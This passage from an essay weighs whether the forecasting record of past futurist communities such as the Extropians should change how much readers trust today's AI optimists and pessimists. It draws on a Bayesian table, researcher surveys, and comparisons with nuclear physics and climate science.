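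The community also expected machines to match people at a wide range of intellectual work when few others did. If a reliable community had a 60% chance of getting this right and an unreliable one had 20%, the odds that the community is reliable become 0.4 × 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.24 to 0.18. The reader's confidence rises to 57%, slightly higher than at the start.

The next table gives every failure the same likelihoods as molecular manufacturing and every success the same likelihoods as AI. It also treats the forecasts as independent.

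| Forecasts counted | Chance that the community is reliable |
|---|---|
| Failure on molecular manufacturing | 31% |
| That failure and success on AI | 57% |
| Both of these and success on digital cash | 80% |
| Molecular manufacturing, AI, and failures on launch costs and medicine | 21% |
| All five | 44% |
| Molecular manufacturing and AI, with AI as a failure because the institute's dates were too early | 16% |

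The second and last rows cover the same two technologies and differ only in whether the reader scores the general expectation that machines would become very capable or the specific guess that the Singularity Institute would build such a machine by about 2010. Both choices are defensible, so critics and defenders can each pick the one that suits them.

Readers could also dispute the likelihoods. If an unreliable community had a 40% chance of being right about AI, perhaps because science fiction had made the idea familiar, the figure in the second row would fall from 57% to 40%.

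A reader might put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the community is reliable and at 3% if it isn't. The lowest figure in the table then gives a risk of about 7%, and the highest gives about 25%. The record can therefore change the reader's estimate by a factor of three or more, but it can't take it below 3%, because the reader would put the risk that high even if the community were unreliable.

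These forecasts don't show whether the community judges danger well. Grey goo and molecular war both depended on the assembler, which was never built, so nobody learned whether the fears were sound. A reader who trusts the community about AI progress therefore needs a separate reason to trust it about extinction.

### The same record applied to the optimists

The Extropians were mostly optimists, and most of their failed forecasts were about benefits, including cheap spaceflight, material abundance and much longer lives. Yet critics usually cite this precedent against people who fear AI.

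On 9 January 2026 Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. All four had been prominent on the Extropians' list more than twenty years earlier. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the meeting, and its writer makes clear that he is on the pro-AI side.

Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds superhuman AI with today's methods, everyone will die, because nobody can inspect how such systems work. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. More replied that not using advanced AI is also very dangerous, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI could help to stop it. Other participants preferred several imperfect layers of protection to Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety. Vita-More said that the participants had known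 each other for decades and were "not aligned."

The same network has therefore produced both extreme hope and extreme fear. Somebody who belonged to it probably thinks superhuman AI is possible and extremely important, but we can't tell from their membership whether they want to build it. If the network's record makes Yudkowsky's forecast less credible, it must also make More's less credible.

The futurists' record may weaken More's argument even more, because he needs AI to be capable and also to speed up medicine enough to help people alive now, and the futurists' medical forecasts were among their worst. Trusting both men less should make outcomes between paradise and extinction seem more likely, such as AI that changes many jobs and some sciences but leaves ageing unsolved.

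The precedent hardly applies to optimists from outside these communities. Yann LeCun argues that companies will improve AI gradually and that defences will keep pace with attacks. His argument doesn't rely on the Extropians' hopes, so his critics have to answer it directly. Robin Hanson did belong to the network, but he expected slower change and criticised its bolder forecasts at the time, so it would be unfair to score him as low as the people he disagreed with.

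### How tightly today's camps are bundled

Yudkowsky and More are unusually committed to their positions, so we need surveys to find out whether AI experts in general hold clustered beliefs.

Field identified his optimistic and pessimistic groupings by mapping every pair of beliefs that correlated at 0.25 or more, well below the 0.44 that Joshi reported for two unrelated political questions. His respondents also combined beliefs from both sides. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. Respondents' views on whether AIs might one day have welfare that matters morally had little connection with their other answers.

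The difference between professions looks larger. On a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. But every average Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers he surveyed also came from a single fellowship programme.

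Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. That fits his explanation, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, including Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

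Larger surveys also find that beliefs about AI cluster only loosely. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a similar mixture from an October 2026 online poll, though with only 103 researchers it is weaker evidence. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk within five years.

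The camps look much further apart when researchers select people for their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants. The concerned group estimated a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 160 times the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12%. Long discussion did little to bring the groups closer together.

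In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. The two sides disagreed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and about what present systems can do. They differed over how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

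The Extropians built libertarian politics into their programme, whereas the AI camps seem to disagree about forecasts and causes. If they really do, evidence could in principle bring them together. But Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said in public, and those people may have given reasons other than the ones that first persuaded them.

Among the general public, worries about AI can cluster without a wider set of values behind them. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 respondents into four groups, one of which was highly concerned about every kind of AI risk in the survey. But *Conditional Values* (2026) found that people's broader values, such as their views on religion or personal freedom, accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in whether they viewed AI favourably.

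On this evidence, the earlier communities resemble today's activists and podcast guests more than they resemble AI researchers as a whole. Researchers often take seriously outcomes that the leading figures in each camp consider almost impossible.

### Nuclear physics and climate science

People who take AI risk seriously often prefer a comparison with nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Soon afterwards Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs. A small group had taken a theoretical possibility seriously, and the expert who ridiculed it was wrong. One of the texts in Field's experiment, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, takes its title from Rutherford's remark, and participants rated it more favourably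 than the other three.

The nuclear case is also somewhat reassuring. During the war, physicists worried that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, but they correctly calculated that it would not. Later hopes of electricity "too cheap to meter" were not met. So experts in one field underestimated a technology, disproved one fear of extinction and promised too much abundance.

The physicists could dismiss that fear because they had a well-tested theory of how nuclei react. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what goals a very capable system will have. The Szilard example is also as selective as Ben Garfinkel's, since people remember Szilard because he was right. A fair reference class would include all the physicists and chemists, such as Drexler, who proposed theoretical possibilities that came to nothing.

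Field compares AI safety to climate change, where scepticism delayed policy, and thinks scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic in the same way. But climate scientists have decades of temperature measurements, and their models have mostly predicted the warming that followed. Researchers can similarly check forecasts about the length of tasks an AI system can do, but not forecasts about extinction. Climate scientists also agree on the main cause of the warming, while informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold. Someone with no time to study climate change can reasonably defer to climate scientists, but there is no comparable consensus on AI to defer to.

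The history of nuclear physics is a reason not to dismiss a technology because it sounds fantastic, though AI's own progress is now better evidence for that. The futurist communities are more useful for judging confident dates and promises about medicine or manufacturing. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether people could recover after losing control of a machine more intelligent than themselves, and none of these histories closely matches that question.
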